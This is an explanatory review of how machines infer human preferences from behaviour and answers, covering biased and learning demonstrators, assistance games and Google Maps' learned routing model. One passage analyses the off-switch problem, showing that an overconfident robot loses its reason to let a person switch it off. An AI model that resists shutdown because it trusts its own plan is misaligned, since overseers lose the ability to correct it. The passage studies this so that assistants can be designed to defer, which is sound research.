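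Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption doesn't rule out absurd explanations, such as that the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always plans badly. The researchers therefore tried two algorithms, each of which adds another assumption.

The first algorithm assumes that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then uses the network to infer the rewards in the others. The second assumes that the person acts close to optimally. It trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then uses the person's behaviour to adjust the network and the rewards together.

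The researchers tested both algorithms on simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. Five demonstrators each had one bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, or too much or too little confidence that moves would go as intended. A sixth was optimal, and each of the six also had a noisy version. The scores below are the percentage of the possible reward that an optimal planner earned using the inferred rewards.

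| Assumption about the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned, starting from near-optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Noisily rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Optimal, with exact planning | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

The first four methods all used the same kind of neural network, which plans only approximately. Among these methods, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. The last method replaced the network with an exact calculation and did better than both learning algorithms on every demonstrator without noise, including the biased ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

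This conclusion is too pessimistic for noisy demonstrators, who are more like real people. The exact method did much worse on noisy demonstrators, and both learning algorithms beat it on average. But the comparison left out an exact planner that allows for the right amount of noise, which might have beaten all three methods.

The researchers also ran the second algorithm without its near-optimal starting point. For the optimal demonstrator, this version predicted 72.4 per cent of actions in new grids, more than any other method, but acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6 per cent of the possible total. The exact method earned 98.1 per cent but predicted only 25.7 per cent of actions. Actions were hard to predict partly because several moves are often equally good. Even so, anyone choosing between these methods by their predictions would have picked the one that learned almost nothing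 about what the demonstrator wanted.

### Going directly from behaviour to rewards

Schwarzer and colleagues also use tasks with known rewards, but don't model planning. One part of their system condenses recorded behaviour into a list of numbers that describes the task. Another part takes this list and any state, and predicts the reward there. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions.

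With enough data, each prediction approaches the average reward in that state across the training tasks that produced the same behaviour. Planning with this average is the best an observer can do if they can't tell those tasks apart, because a policy's expected total reward depends only on the expected rewards. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the right answer and that training finds it.

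Of the two drivers who avoid turns, one finds each turn as bad as five extra minutes, and the other wrongly believes that each turn takes five minutes. If 40 per cent of the turn-avoiding drivers in the training data hold the false belief, the system predicts a dislike of 0.6 × 5 = 3 minutes per turn. On trip 1, route A then counts as 29 minutes and route B as 24, so an app using the prediction recommends B. The app would recommend A if more than 73 per cent of such drivers held the false belief. The system can learn this percentage from examples with known rewards, but not from the record of trips.

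The percentage has to be the same among the people the app serves as among the people the researchers recruit. If the researchers recruit newcomers, most of whom misjudge turns, and the app then serves residents who know the roads well, it will send drivers who hate turns along route A. Shah and colleagues' first algorithm also relies on people erring in the same way across tasks. They call this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

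Schwarzer and colleagues tested their system in simulation. In one test, a robot arm had to learn to pick up an object and move it from demonstrations in which the arm only reached towards the goal. Policies learned from the inferred rewards closed 82 per cent of the initial distance to the goal, compared with 90 per cent for policies learned from the true rewards. Standard imitation methods made no progress. The system also worked with demonstrations that always reached for the wrong place, as long as the error depended consistently on the goal. In the grids from 2019, it matched or beat Shah and colleagues' first algorithm for all twelve demonstrators.

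These results took a lot of labelled data, and none of the tests involved people. The robot tests normally used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states whose rewards were known. In a separate test with misleading demonstrations, the researchers cut this to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. The arm still closed half the distance in a simple reaching task, but almost none when it had to move an object. Some inferred reward functions gave high scores to bad states that the labelled data didn't cover, and the arm learned to seek out those states.

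### People who are still learning

The methods so far treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, but a commuter new to a city may spend weeks trying different roads. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out what an observer can learn from someone who is still learning, under two assumptions.

The weaker assumption is that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best action simply by assuming it is the one the person chose last. But the observer can't learn how the other actions compare, which is also true when the person always chooses optimally.

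The stronger assumption is that the person is noisily rational about their current estimates of each action's value, and that these estimates approach the truth. The observer can then estimate these values from the logarithm of how often the person has taken each action. The error shrinks as the early choices become a smaller part of the record.

The observer's estimate can take a long time to approach the true value. Suppose a commuter picks between two roads at random for the first 100 mornings, and after that takes the better one 80 per cent of the time. With σ = 1, the true difference in value is 1.39. The observer's estimate is 0.62 after 200 mornings, 1.21 after 1,000 and 1.37 after 10,000, which is about forty years of commuting. An observer who knew when the learning ended could discard the early mornings, but the method doesn't assume the observer knows this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues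 give only proofs, with no tests on human or simulated data.

Some people never learn the truth because they misread their own experience. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly tries options that either work or fail each time. If the user mistakes 40 per cent of failures for successes, an option that works half the time will seem to work 70 per cent of the time. This user makes the same choices as an unbiased user whose option works 70 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which of the two users made them, however many there are.

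Confirmation bias leads people to disregard failures of an option they already trust. One proposed test is for the observer to make that option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will abandon it, while a biased user who is confident enough in it will keep choosing it. But the test doesn't work for every kind of bias, and few people would want an app to make their choices fail on purpose to see how they react.

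### Foresight that depends on the situation

The model behind Google Maps assumes that travellers consider all their options for the next ten road segments, wherever they are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let this distance vary from moment to moment. They used recordings of 52 people crossing simulated roads on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway.

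The method trains several policies that share one reward function but add it up over different numbers of steps, such as 2, 3, 5 or 10 for the pedestrians. A separate network sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation. This assumes that people want the same things however far ahead they look. The table gives the share of people's actions that each method predicted correctly in episodes held back from training.

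| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying foresight clearly improved the predictions, though direct imitation still predicted better. It is much less clear that varying foresight improved the inferred preferences. The resulting rewards correlated with those of the standard method at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Rewards from repeated runs of a single method correlated at about 0.80 to 0.88, so varying foresight changed the rewards little more than retraining did.

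Kim, Jeong and colleagues also looked for links between foresight and personality. More anxious pedestrians varied their foresight less, but this link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task performance. More impulsive drivers looked further ahead near other cars, while more impulsive pedestrians seemed to look less far ahead, though the pedestrian result could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that impulsive people adjust more strongly in whichever direction the task requires. But the estimates for drivers varied a lot between training runs, so it is uncertain whether they measure real foresight.

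### Setting a limit on people's mistakes

An observer can also infer preferences without a model of how people err. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only an upper limit on how much each person loses by not choosing perfectly. The method keeps the reward functions under which each person's loss stays within their limit.

For example, suppose two drivers share the same preferences and find each turn as bad as u extra minutes. One always takes route B on trip 1 and loses at most a minute by doing so. B takes 24 minutes with no turns and A takes 20 minutes with three, so

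24 − (20 + 3u) ≤ 1

and u is at least 1. The other driver always takes route D on trip 2, also losing at most a minute. D takes 25 minutes with two turns and C takes 30 minutes with one, so

(25 + 2u) − (30 + u) ≤ 1

and u is at most 6. The observer has narrowed u to between 1 and 6 without assuming that either driver is optimal or noisily rational.

The result depends on how well the limits are chosen. If both drivers care only about time and the first has a false belief about turns, that driver loses four minutes by taking B. A limit of one minute then excludes the true value, u = 0. A limit of four minutes would keep the true value, but the observer could then infer from trip 1 only that the driver doesn't enjoy turns.

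Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew where one portal led and ignored the rest. The researchers measured error as the gap, under the inferred rewards, between the best possible score and the score of the truly best policy. The error dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. The error for maximum entropy stayed at about 0.55, because that method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do most, and most of them ignored any given portal.

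They found a similar pattern when they trained a language model to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. Their model scored the right answer above a nearly right one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for a model trained with maximum entropy.

When the limits are unknown, the researchers suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while checking how well the results perform. This works for arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer. But to check the results for a driver, the observer would already need to know something about what the driver wants.

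## Does asking people work better than watching them?

Asking people works better than watching them when a question offers a choice that daily life doesn't, because the answer can help tell apart explanations that all fit their everyday behaviour. But an answer is also behaviour, so an observer still needs a model of how people answer questions.

### Answers and corrections as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback as noisily rational choices. To interpret one, the observer has to specify which options the person was choosing from and what each option means for the machine's behaviour. The probability that the person picks option c is then

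P(c | r) ∝ exp(r(ψ(c))/σ)

where ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c stands for, r(ψ(c)) is its total reward and σ is the noise scale.

| What the person does | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Drives a route | Every possible route | That route |
| Picks one of two suggested routes | The two routes | That route |
| Pushes a robot arm aside | Every possible push | The planned movement, bent to pass through the new position |
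| Switches a robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Staying still from then on, or carrying on as planned |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Every instruction they might have given | Any path that fits the instruction |

The options a person passed over matter as much as the one they chose. For example, a robot told not to go into the water could obey by never moving, but someone who wanted that would probably have told it to stay still. The robot can therefore infer that it should move.

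With comparisons, the observer sets the options and so can't be wrong about what they were, as the observer was with the driver of the tall van. But a choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, while a demonstration picks out one path from a huge number. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best when the robot knew little, and that comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning.

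### Questions about trips nobody makes

The driver with two regular trips either dislikes each turn as much as five extra minutes or wrongly believes that each turn adds five minutes. No record of trips can separate these explanations, but a question can, if it states the travel times:

*Would you rather have a drive that takes exactly 20 minutes and has eight turns, or one that takes exactly 40 minutes and has none?*

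A driver who dislikes turns counts the first drive as 60 minutes and should choose the second. A driver with the false belief accepts the stated times and cares only about time, so should choose the first. If drivers' answers are as noisy as their driving choices, each type gives the expected answer about 93 per cent of the time. One answer therefore multiplies the odds between the two explanations by about 12. Asking about the real routes on trip 1, which differ by four minutes, would multiply the odds by only about two.

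Questions can also distinguish between reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. In the earlier network, the routes from o to d through x and through y were equally good, and three different reward functions fitted the driver's choices. Suppose the observer asks whether the driver would rather take a trip from o that ends at x or one that ends at y. Because the two trips end in different places, the potentials no longer cancel, and the three functions give different predictions. With σ = 1, the driver picks x 88 per cent of the time under the true rewards, 98 per cent under the shaped rewards and 50 per cent under the logarithmic estimate. An observer can also ask whether the driver prefers dry days, which no choice of route reveals.

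### How people answer

These inferences assume that people answer the question as the observer meant it. A driver who can't believe that a drive with eight turns takes 20 minutes may silently add 40 minutes and choose the other drive, as a driver who dislikes turns would. A driver asked only about the road from o to x may think about the rest of the journey out of habit and find the two roads equally good. An observer who takes that answer literally will wrongly adopt the logarithmic estimate.

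People's answers can also depend on things unrelated to what they want, as in the anchoring experiment with social security numbers. Jeon and colleagues cite studies showing that people reward or punish a robot for doing better or worse than they expected, which can distort their ratings. A passenger might rate a 25-minute trip highly after expecting 30 minutes, and rate a 22-minute trip poorly after expecting 18. Taken literally, these ratings would mean that the passenger prefers longer trips.

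What people say can also conflict with what they do. Economists have found that people often say they would pay more for something than they actually pay when real money is involved, a gap known as hypothetical bias. Alice, who set out for the vegetarian café and stopped for donuts, would have said at home that she preferred the café. An observer who knows both her answer and her behaviour still has to decide how much weight to give each.

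In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested whether people give more useful answers when they know what to pay attention to. Their robot arm learns to carry a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. People who demonstrate such a task often neglect a feature of it, such as the distance to the person. The method keeps what the demonstrations showed about the other features, discards what they implied about the neglected one, and then asks people to compare movements that differ in it. In simulation, the robot performed 13 per cent better after five questions than it did with standard methods of choosing questions.

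The researchers then gave 12 people four objectives, such as keeping the mug upright, and asked them ten questions per task. Sometimes the robot also told them which feature it was unsure about. The better questions and the explanations each significantly improved the reward function that the robot learned, and they worked better together. Because the objectives stayed the same, this suggests that unguided answers leave out something people were trying to convey. But part of the gain may come from the behavioural model, which the researchers changed to assume that people given an explanation attend only to the named feature.

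The robot learned more with explanations, but participants didn't clearly feel that the explanations helped them express what it needed to learn. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference in how they felt. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others. Weighting was also a problem in the simulations. When only one feature was in doubt, the benefit of explanations faded after the first few questions, because answers about that feature alone can't show how to balance it against the rest.

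### Giving the person a reason to teach

So far, the observer has learned from someone who wasn't necessarily trying to help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot act in the same environment. The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both receive the same reward, so the robot does well only if the person gets what they want. For example, a robot that learns that someone wants coffee should make it for them, rather than try to get coffee for itself.

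The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot assumes the person is ignoring it.

| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
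|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.0 |

The person loses 0.02 by making one of each but gains 4.1 from the robot's later work. Teaching the robot this way is worthwhile whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The person therefore has a reason not to do the task as well as they can, contrary to the assumption behind standard inverse reinforcement learning.

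Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert and teaching demonstrations in a simulated grid, using 500 random reward functions and a robot that inferred rewards by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In their example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good areas. The robot lost less reward after teaching demonstrations, with both three and ten features. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that teaching also emerges in larger games.

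Teaching sometimes works only if the robot expects it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A person working alone would have to start at the side for the first shape but could start in either place for the second. A robot that assumes the person is working alone therefore treats a block at the side as only twice as likely under the first shape as under the second.

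Suppose this robot starts out 75 per cent sure that the person wants the second shape. If the person puts a block at the side, the robot's confidence drops only to 60 per cent, so it still puts the last block on top. If the person puts a block on top, the robot becomes certain of the second shape. The person cannot get the first shape whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the second.

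A robot that expects to be taught infers that someone who wanted the second shape would have started on top, since this is no harder and makes their goal clear. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean that the person wants the first shape, however sure it was beforehand that they wanted the second. The proof assumes that the person reasons almost perfectly, so someone who wanted the second shape but started at the side without thinking would get the wrong one.

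People and machines can also develop such conventions through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms proven to learn to play repeated games of this kind, now usually called assistance games. The person's preference can change from round to round, and the assistant sees only the person's action and the resulting reward. Over many rounds, the pair earns at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

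### Acting while still uncertain

A machine that accounts for several possibilities about what someone wants can act differently from one that assumes the most likely explanation is true. Suppose the app estimates a 60 per cent chance that the driver has the false belief about turns. As before, wrongly recommending route A on trip 1 is as bad for the driver as losing 11 minutes, and wrongly recommending B is as bad as losing 4.

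| What the app does | Expected loss in minutes |
|---|---|
| Assumes the false belief and recommends A | 4.4 |
| Weighs both explanations and recommends B | 2.4 |
| Asks about the 20-minute and 40-minute drives, then recommends a route | 0.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that can learn nothing more should act on its average estimate of θ, much as Schwarzer and colleagues' system plans with average rewards. An uncertain app then acts just like one that is certain of the average. Uncertainty matters while the app can still learn, because it gives the app a reason to ask questions. An app that is already certain would gain nothing from any answer.

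*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes the earlier result that a robot can have reason to keep its off switch if it is unsure what a person wants and treats being switched off as evidence of what they want. Suppose a robot's plan is worth 10 to the person if the robot has understood them and −10 if it hasn't, and switching it off is worth 0. If the robot is 60 per cent sure it has understood them, going ahead regardless is worth 2 on average. Letting the person decide whether to switch it off is worth 6 on average, provided they always judge correctly.

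People also make mistakes when they use the switch. With these stakes, the robot gains from leaving the switch alone only if the person is more likely to judge correctly than the robot thinks its own plan is to be right. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan would need a person who is right more than 99 per cent of the time, so an overconfident robot loses its reason to defer.

### When the true preference isn't among the candidates

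A machine can become overconfident even if it starts out uncertain and updates its probabilities correctly. Suppose the driver doesn't mind turns and knows the travel times, but dislikes each narrow street as much as five extra minutes. Route A has three narrow streets, B has none, C has one and D has two. Each route happens to have as many narrow streets as turns, so the driver makes the same choices as before.

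The app considers only two explanations, that the driver dislikes turns or that the driver has a false belief about them. When it asks about the two drives, the driver chooses the 20-minute one, because the question doesn't mention narrow streets. After two such answers, the app goes from even odds to more than 99 per cent confidence that the driver has the false belief. It then recommends route A, which is worse for this driver by the equivalent of 11 minutes. If the driver ignores the recommendation, the app can attribute that to the false belief too.

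One safeguard is to check whether any candidate explains the person's behaviour well. Lazarski and Fisac note that a robot seeing actions that are very unlikely under all its hypotheses would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. This check wouldn't help here, because the driver gives the same answers a mistaken driver would. The app could learn about the narrow streets by asking an open question, such as why the driver avoids route A.

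Language models make open questions more practical because they can generate new candidates during a conversation. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) tested this in simulations where the robot had no list of possible goals. Two earlier kinds of system made about 13 mistakes per interaction, while the new method made three or four when it could ask questions. Questions account for only part of this improvement, because the methods also differ in other ways.

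### Deciding whether to ask

Each question takes the person's time, and some answers are useless. If the app is planning only trip 2, asking whether the driver dislikes turns would not help, because route D is at least as good as C either way. The answer would remove as much uncertainty as before without changing the recommendation.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that decides when to ask users what they mean. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much better it could act after each answer, and subtracts a penalty for making the user read and reply. It asks only if asking still comes out better than acting immediately.

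In one test, assistants cooked for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

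In a second test, REVOIR answered ambiguous questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked them fewer questions and relied on their corrections instead. This reduced the total number of exchanges, which rose for every other method in the comparison. Both tests used simulated users, so the results don't show how well REVOIR works with people who misread a question or don't know what they want.

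### Assistance games with real people

Before 2025, researchers had mostly studied assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next action, and learns to act by searching through possible continuations.

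To train the assistant, the researchers needed a behavioural model of the builder. They compared several with recordings of five people.

| Model of the builder | Prediction error | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

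The noisily rational model, which resembles the model used in most inverse reinforcement learning, predicted people's actions very poorly and built much faster than they did. Assistants trained with such models also performed worst when paired with other models of the builder. The researchers chose the model that combines imitation and planning. When paired with this simulated builder, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179.

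Sixteen people then built houses alone and with three different assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. Participants were impressed by how the new assistant handled corrections. After someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones without asking. The researchers had given every participant a plan to follow, so the assistant never had to work out a goal that a participant had chosen.

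## Do better route suggestions show that travellers' preferences were found?

The learned model in Google Maps matches people's trips more often than the hand-tuned costs did, and Barnes and colleagues describe what it learned as travellers' "latent preferences". Rawat and Rust repeat the claim, writing that the trips revealed how people trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The improvement is good evidence that the model predicts trips better, but much weaker evidence that it identified what travellers want.

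Barnes defines the match rate as the percentage of recorded trips that follow the suggested route exactly, so it reflects travellers' mistakes as well as their preferences. The commuter who overestimates tailbacks takes the river road every morning, so an app that suggests the river road gets a perfect score. An app that suggested the ring road would score zero on the same trips, even though taking that road would save the driver three minutes a day on average. The match rate is a fair guide to what people want only if they rarely make serious mistakes, which is probably true of most car journeys.

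Some of the preferences on Rawat and Rust's list would also have been hard to learn. Hills and scenery aren't among the road features Barnes and colleagues list as model inputs, so the model may have picked them up only indirectly, through the separate adjustment for each road segment. Discarding unusually long trips probably removed some trips by people who had gone out of their way for a view.

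### Why routing is an easy case

Travellers type in their destination, so the model doesn't have to work out their goal. In the example of Alice and the donut shop, the observer had to infer her goal. The road network is known too, apart from errors in the map.

Few features matter much. Choosing routes by travel time alone matched 40.3 per cent of drives in the test areas. Demonstrations are also plentiful. The 110 million trips, of about 100 segments each, average roughly 50 passes over each road segment in the world, with far more on main roads and far fewer on side streets.

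Most importantly, Google uses the reward function on the same roads where it collected the trips. The training and test trips came from the same two weeks, so almost nothing changed between them. A reward function distorted by potential shaping or by travellers' false beliefs would easily pass such a test, because these errors cause problems when the environment changes. A bad suggestion also delays the traveller by only a few minutes, and the traveller can ignore it. A system that had to infer what residents want from their city's planners would have none of these advantages.

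### Where the improvement came from

Barnes and colleagues trained four kinds of reward function with their algorithm, RHIP, and compared them in the nine test areas. The last column measures how little probability each model gave to the routes people drove, so lower is better.

| Reward function | Parameters worldwide | Drives matched | Two-wheeler trips matched | Negative log-likelihood, driving |
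|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned costs | – | 42.7% | 44.8% | – |
| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% | 3.9 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% | 3.6 |
| One adjustment per road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% | 26.7 |
| Neural network and adjustments | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% | 2.9 |

The weighted sum and the neural network apply the same rule to every road in a region. If travellers in general dislike unpaved roads, that dislike should appear in these two components. A segment adjustment applies to a single stretch of road and follows no rule.

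The full model matched 7.6 percentage points more drives than the hand-tuned costs. The adjustments alone achieved 6.5 of those points, or 86 per cent of the gain. Adding them to the neural network contributed 4.0 points, or 53 per cent. For two-wheelers the figures are 86 and 52 per cent. So at least half of the improvement, and perhaps much more, came from treating individual roads as exceptions.

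The rest of the gain is better evidence that preferences were found. Relearning the feature weights raised matches by 2.8 points with only a few thousand parameters, which probably reflects trade-offs that many travellers share. But part of that gain could come from correcting travel times that Google consistently predicts badly on certain kinds of road.

The model with only segment adjustments picked the right route more often than the neural network, but its likelihood, shown in the last column, was far worse. This can happen when a model ranks the best route correctly but gives almost no probability to other routes that people take. Under a noisily rational model, the strength of a preference comes from these probabilities, so wrong probabilities would be a poor guide to how much worse the second-best route is. The match rate doesn't reflect this error because it depends only on the top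 route. Combining the adjustments with the neural network fixed the problem in the test areas.

### The gate in Nottingham

A segment adjustment could represent a real preference. If a road has a lovely view that the map doesn't record, drivers will use it more than its features predict, and the model will raise the road's reward. But the examples that Barnes and colleagues publish all involve errors or gaps in the map.

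In Nottingham, a road had a large gate across it, and Google's map wrongly marked the road as private property. The hand-tuned route scores penalised it heavily and sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers kept using the road because the gate is almost never closed, and the model therefore learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. Total rewards can't rise above zero, so this reward offsets a penalty.

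Suppose the gated road takes 3 minutes, the detour takes 8, and the penalty for private roads is 10. The old system scored the gated road at −13 and the detour at −8, so it suggested the detour. An adjustment of +10 raises the gated road's score to −3, and the app now suggests the route drivers were already taking. Drivers in Nottingham want a short trip, as the old system assumed, and have no special liking for the gate. The adjustment corrects the old system's mistake of penalising this road.

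The correction helps drivers whether or not we call it a preference, but the label matters when something changes. If someone fixes the map and removes the penalty, the +10 adjustment will remain until engineers retrain the model. The road's score would then rise to the limit of zero, as if driving along it took no time, and the app would choose it over a street that takes only 1 minute. A model that had recorded that the gate is open would not make this mistake.

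The opposite error occurred in Spokane, where the map showed a stretch of road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it. Drivers went round through a drive-through, and the model learned a large negative reward for the blocked stretch. Reading that reward as a preference would suggest that people in Spokane strongly dislike this stretch, the same mistake an observer might make about the driver of the tall van. A third example, in Syracuse, is another gated road, though this one does close occasionally.

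Barnes and colleagues chose the Spokane and Syracuse examples by looking for the largest adjustments in each region. The examples are good evidence that the largest adjustments tend to be map errors, but this may not hold for the millions of smaller ones. Checking a random sample of adjustments by hand would better show how many reflect something travellers like or dislike.

### Using one region's model in another

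If a reward function captures what people want, it should also work in other places, at least where people want similar things. Segment adjustments can't be used elsewhere, because each belongs to one road. A newly opened tunnel would also have no adjustment, so the model would have to score it by its features alone.

The other parts of the reward function can be reused in a different region. Barnes and colleagues trained models in five regions and tested each one in the other four. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a model trained in the test region.

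| Trained in | Barcelona | Enschede | Nottingham | Strasbourg | Syracuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 0 | −6.0 | −2.8 | −3.7 | −9.1 |
| Enschede | −1.5 | 0 | −1.7 | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Nottingham | +0.4 | −2.8 | 0 | −1.0 | −4.4 |
| Strasbourg | +0.4 | −3.3 | −0.1 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Syracuse | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −2.7 | 0 |

Accuracy fell in 18 of the 20 cases, and the average drop across all 20 was 2.5 per cent. Barnes and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of local preferences. Drivers in Barcelona may well care about different things from drivers in Syracuse, New York.

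Local data errors would produce a similar pattern. Suppose half the roads marked as unpaved in one region are actually paved. Drivers there will use the paved ones freely, and the model will learn that people hardly mind unpaved roads. In a region with an accurate map, the same model will send drivers down dirt tracks, even if drivers in both regions have the same tastes.

Differences in taste may not fully explain the results in the table. The Barcelona model did very badly in Syracuse, but the Syracuse model did almost as well in Barcelona as the local model. If only tastes differed, each model should do clearly worse in the other region. Perhaps some kinds of road are common around Syracuse and rare around Barcelona, so the Barcelona trips contain little information about how people feel about those roads. Five regions are too few to test this guess.

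To separate the explanations, researchers could correct the map in one region, retrain the model and see whether it transfers better. They could also follow people who move from one region to another. For now, the drops show that the learned weights depend on where the trips came from, but not why. Most of the drops are small, though, which suggests that much of what the feature weights capture is common to all five places.

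### Trips made with the app running

The app suggested a route during every recorded trip. The suggestions presumably influenced some of the trips, although Barnes and colleagues don't report how often people followed them. Tran and colleagues raise the same concern in their review, noting that a platform helped to select these routes and that the routes may not reveal what the population prefers.

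Suppose drivers have no preference between routes A and B, and the app suggests A. If 60 per cent of drivers follow any suggestion and the rest split evenly, A gets 60 + 20 = 80 per cent of trips. An observer who ignores the app's influence will infer that drivers prefer A by ln 4 (about 1.4) times the noise scale. The app will then suggest A with more confidence, and the new trips will seem to confirm that preference.

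Drivers seem to respond to route suggestions. In the experiment in ten US cities described earlier, traffic on the targeted segments sped up after Google changed how its app weighted them, which could happen only if some drivers went where the app sent them. But many drivers ignore the advice. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (2019) reviews several studies in which drivers left the recommended route, and notes that earlier research on GPS records usually couldn't show whether a driver had been following guidance. It also describes a survey by Tang and colleagues in which drivers said they considered speed most. Yet 49.1 per cent of them chose the fuel-efficient route when a prototype navigation screen offered it, so what the screen displays may affect what people choose.

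The app's influence on travellers probably doesn't explain the improvement in the match rate. If the trips leaned towards the old system's suggestions, the old costs should have had an advantage in the comparison, but they did worse. The influence does make the rewards harder to interpret, because they may partly describe what Google Maps used to recommend rather than travellers' preferences.

Randomising the suggestion would solve this. In the example, if the app showed B to half of the drivers, A's share among them would fall from 80 to 20 per cent, and the observer would see that the suggestion had produced the apparent preference for A. If drivers really preferred A, most would take it whichever route the app showed.

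### Six reasons to avoid a toll road

Tran and colleagues use the example of a parent who drives a child to school, goes on to work and buys groceries on the way home. After the city introduces a toll, the parent's recorded trips go around the tolled road. Their review lists six possible reasons for this change, which lead to different forecasts of what would happen if the city removed the toll.

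| Why the trips avoid the toll road | If the city abolishes the toll |
|---|---|
| The toll is too expensive | The parent returns to the road |
| The other road is the only way to reach school on time | The parent stays on the other road |
| The family's car isn't available | The parent still can't use the road |
| The parent doesn't know that the toll road is faster | Nothing changes until the parent finds out |
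| The GPS signal dropped out and the software filled in the wrong road | Nothing changes, because the parent was using the toll road all along |
| Other drivers have jammed the toll road | The parent stays away, and the jam may get worse |

Whichever of the six reasons is true, a flexible reward function can reproduce the recorded trips by lowering the toll road's reward by the right amount, and the match rate will be equally good. Only one of the reasons concerns money. If the toll is £3 and the road saves 10 minutes, a parent who avoids it because of the price values an hour at less than £18. A parent who avoids it for any of the other reasons might value an hour at £5 or £50.

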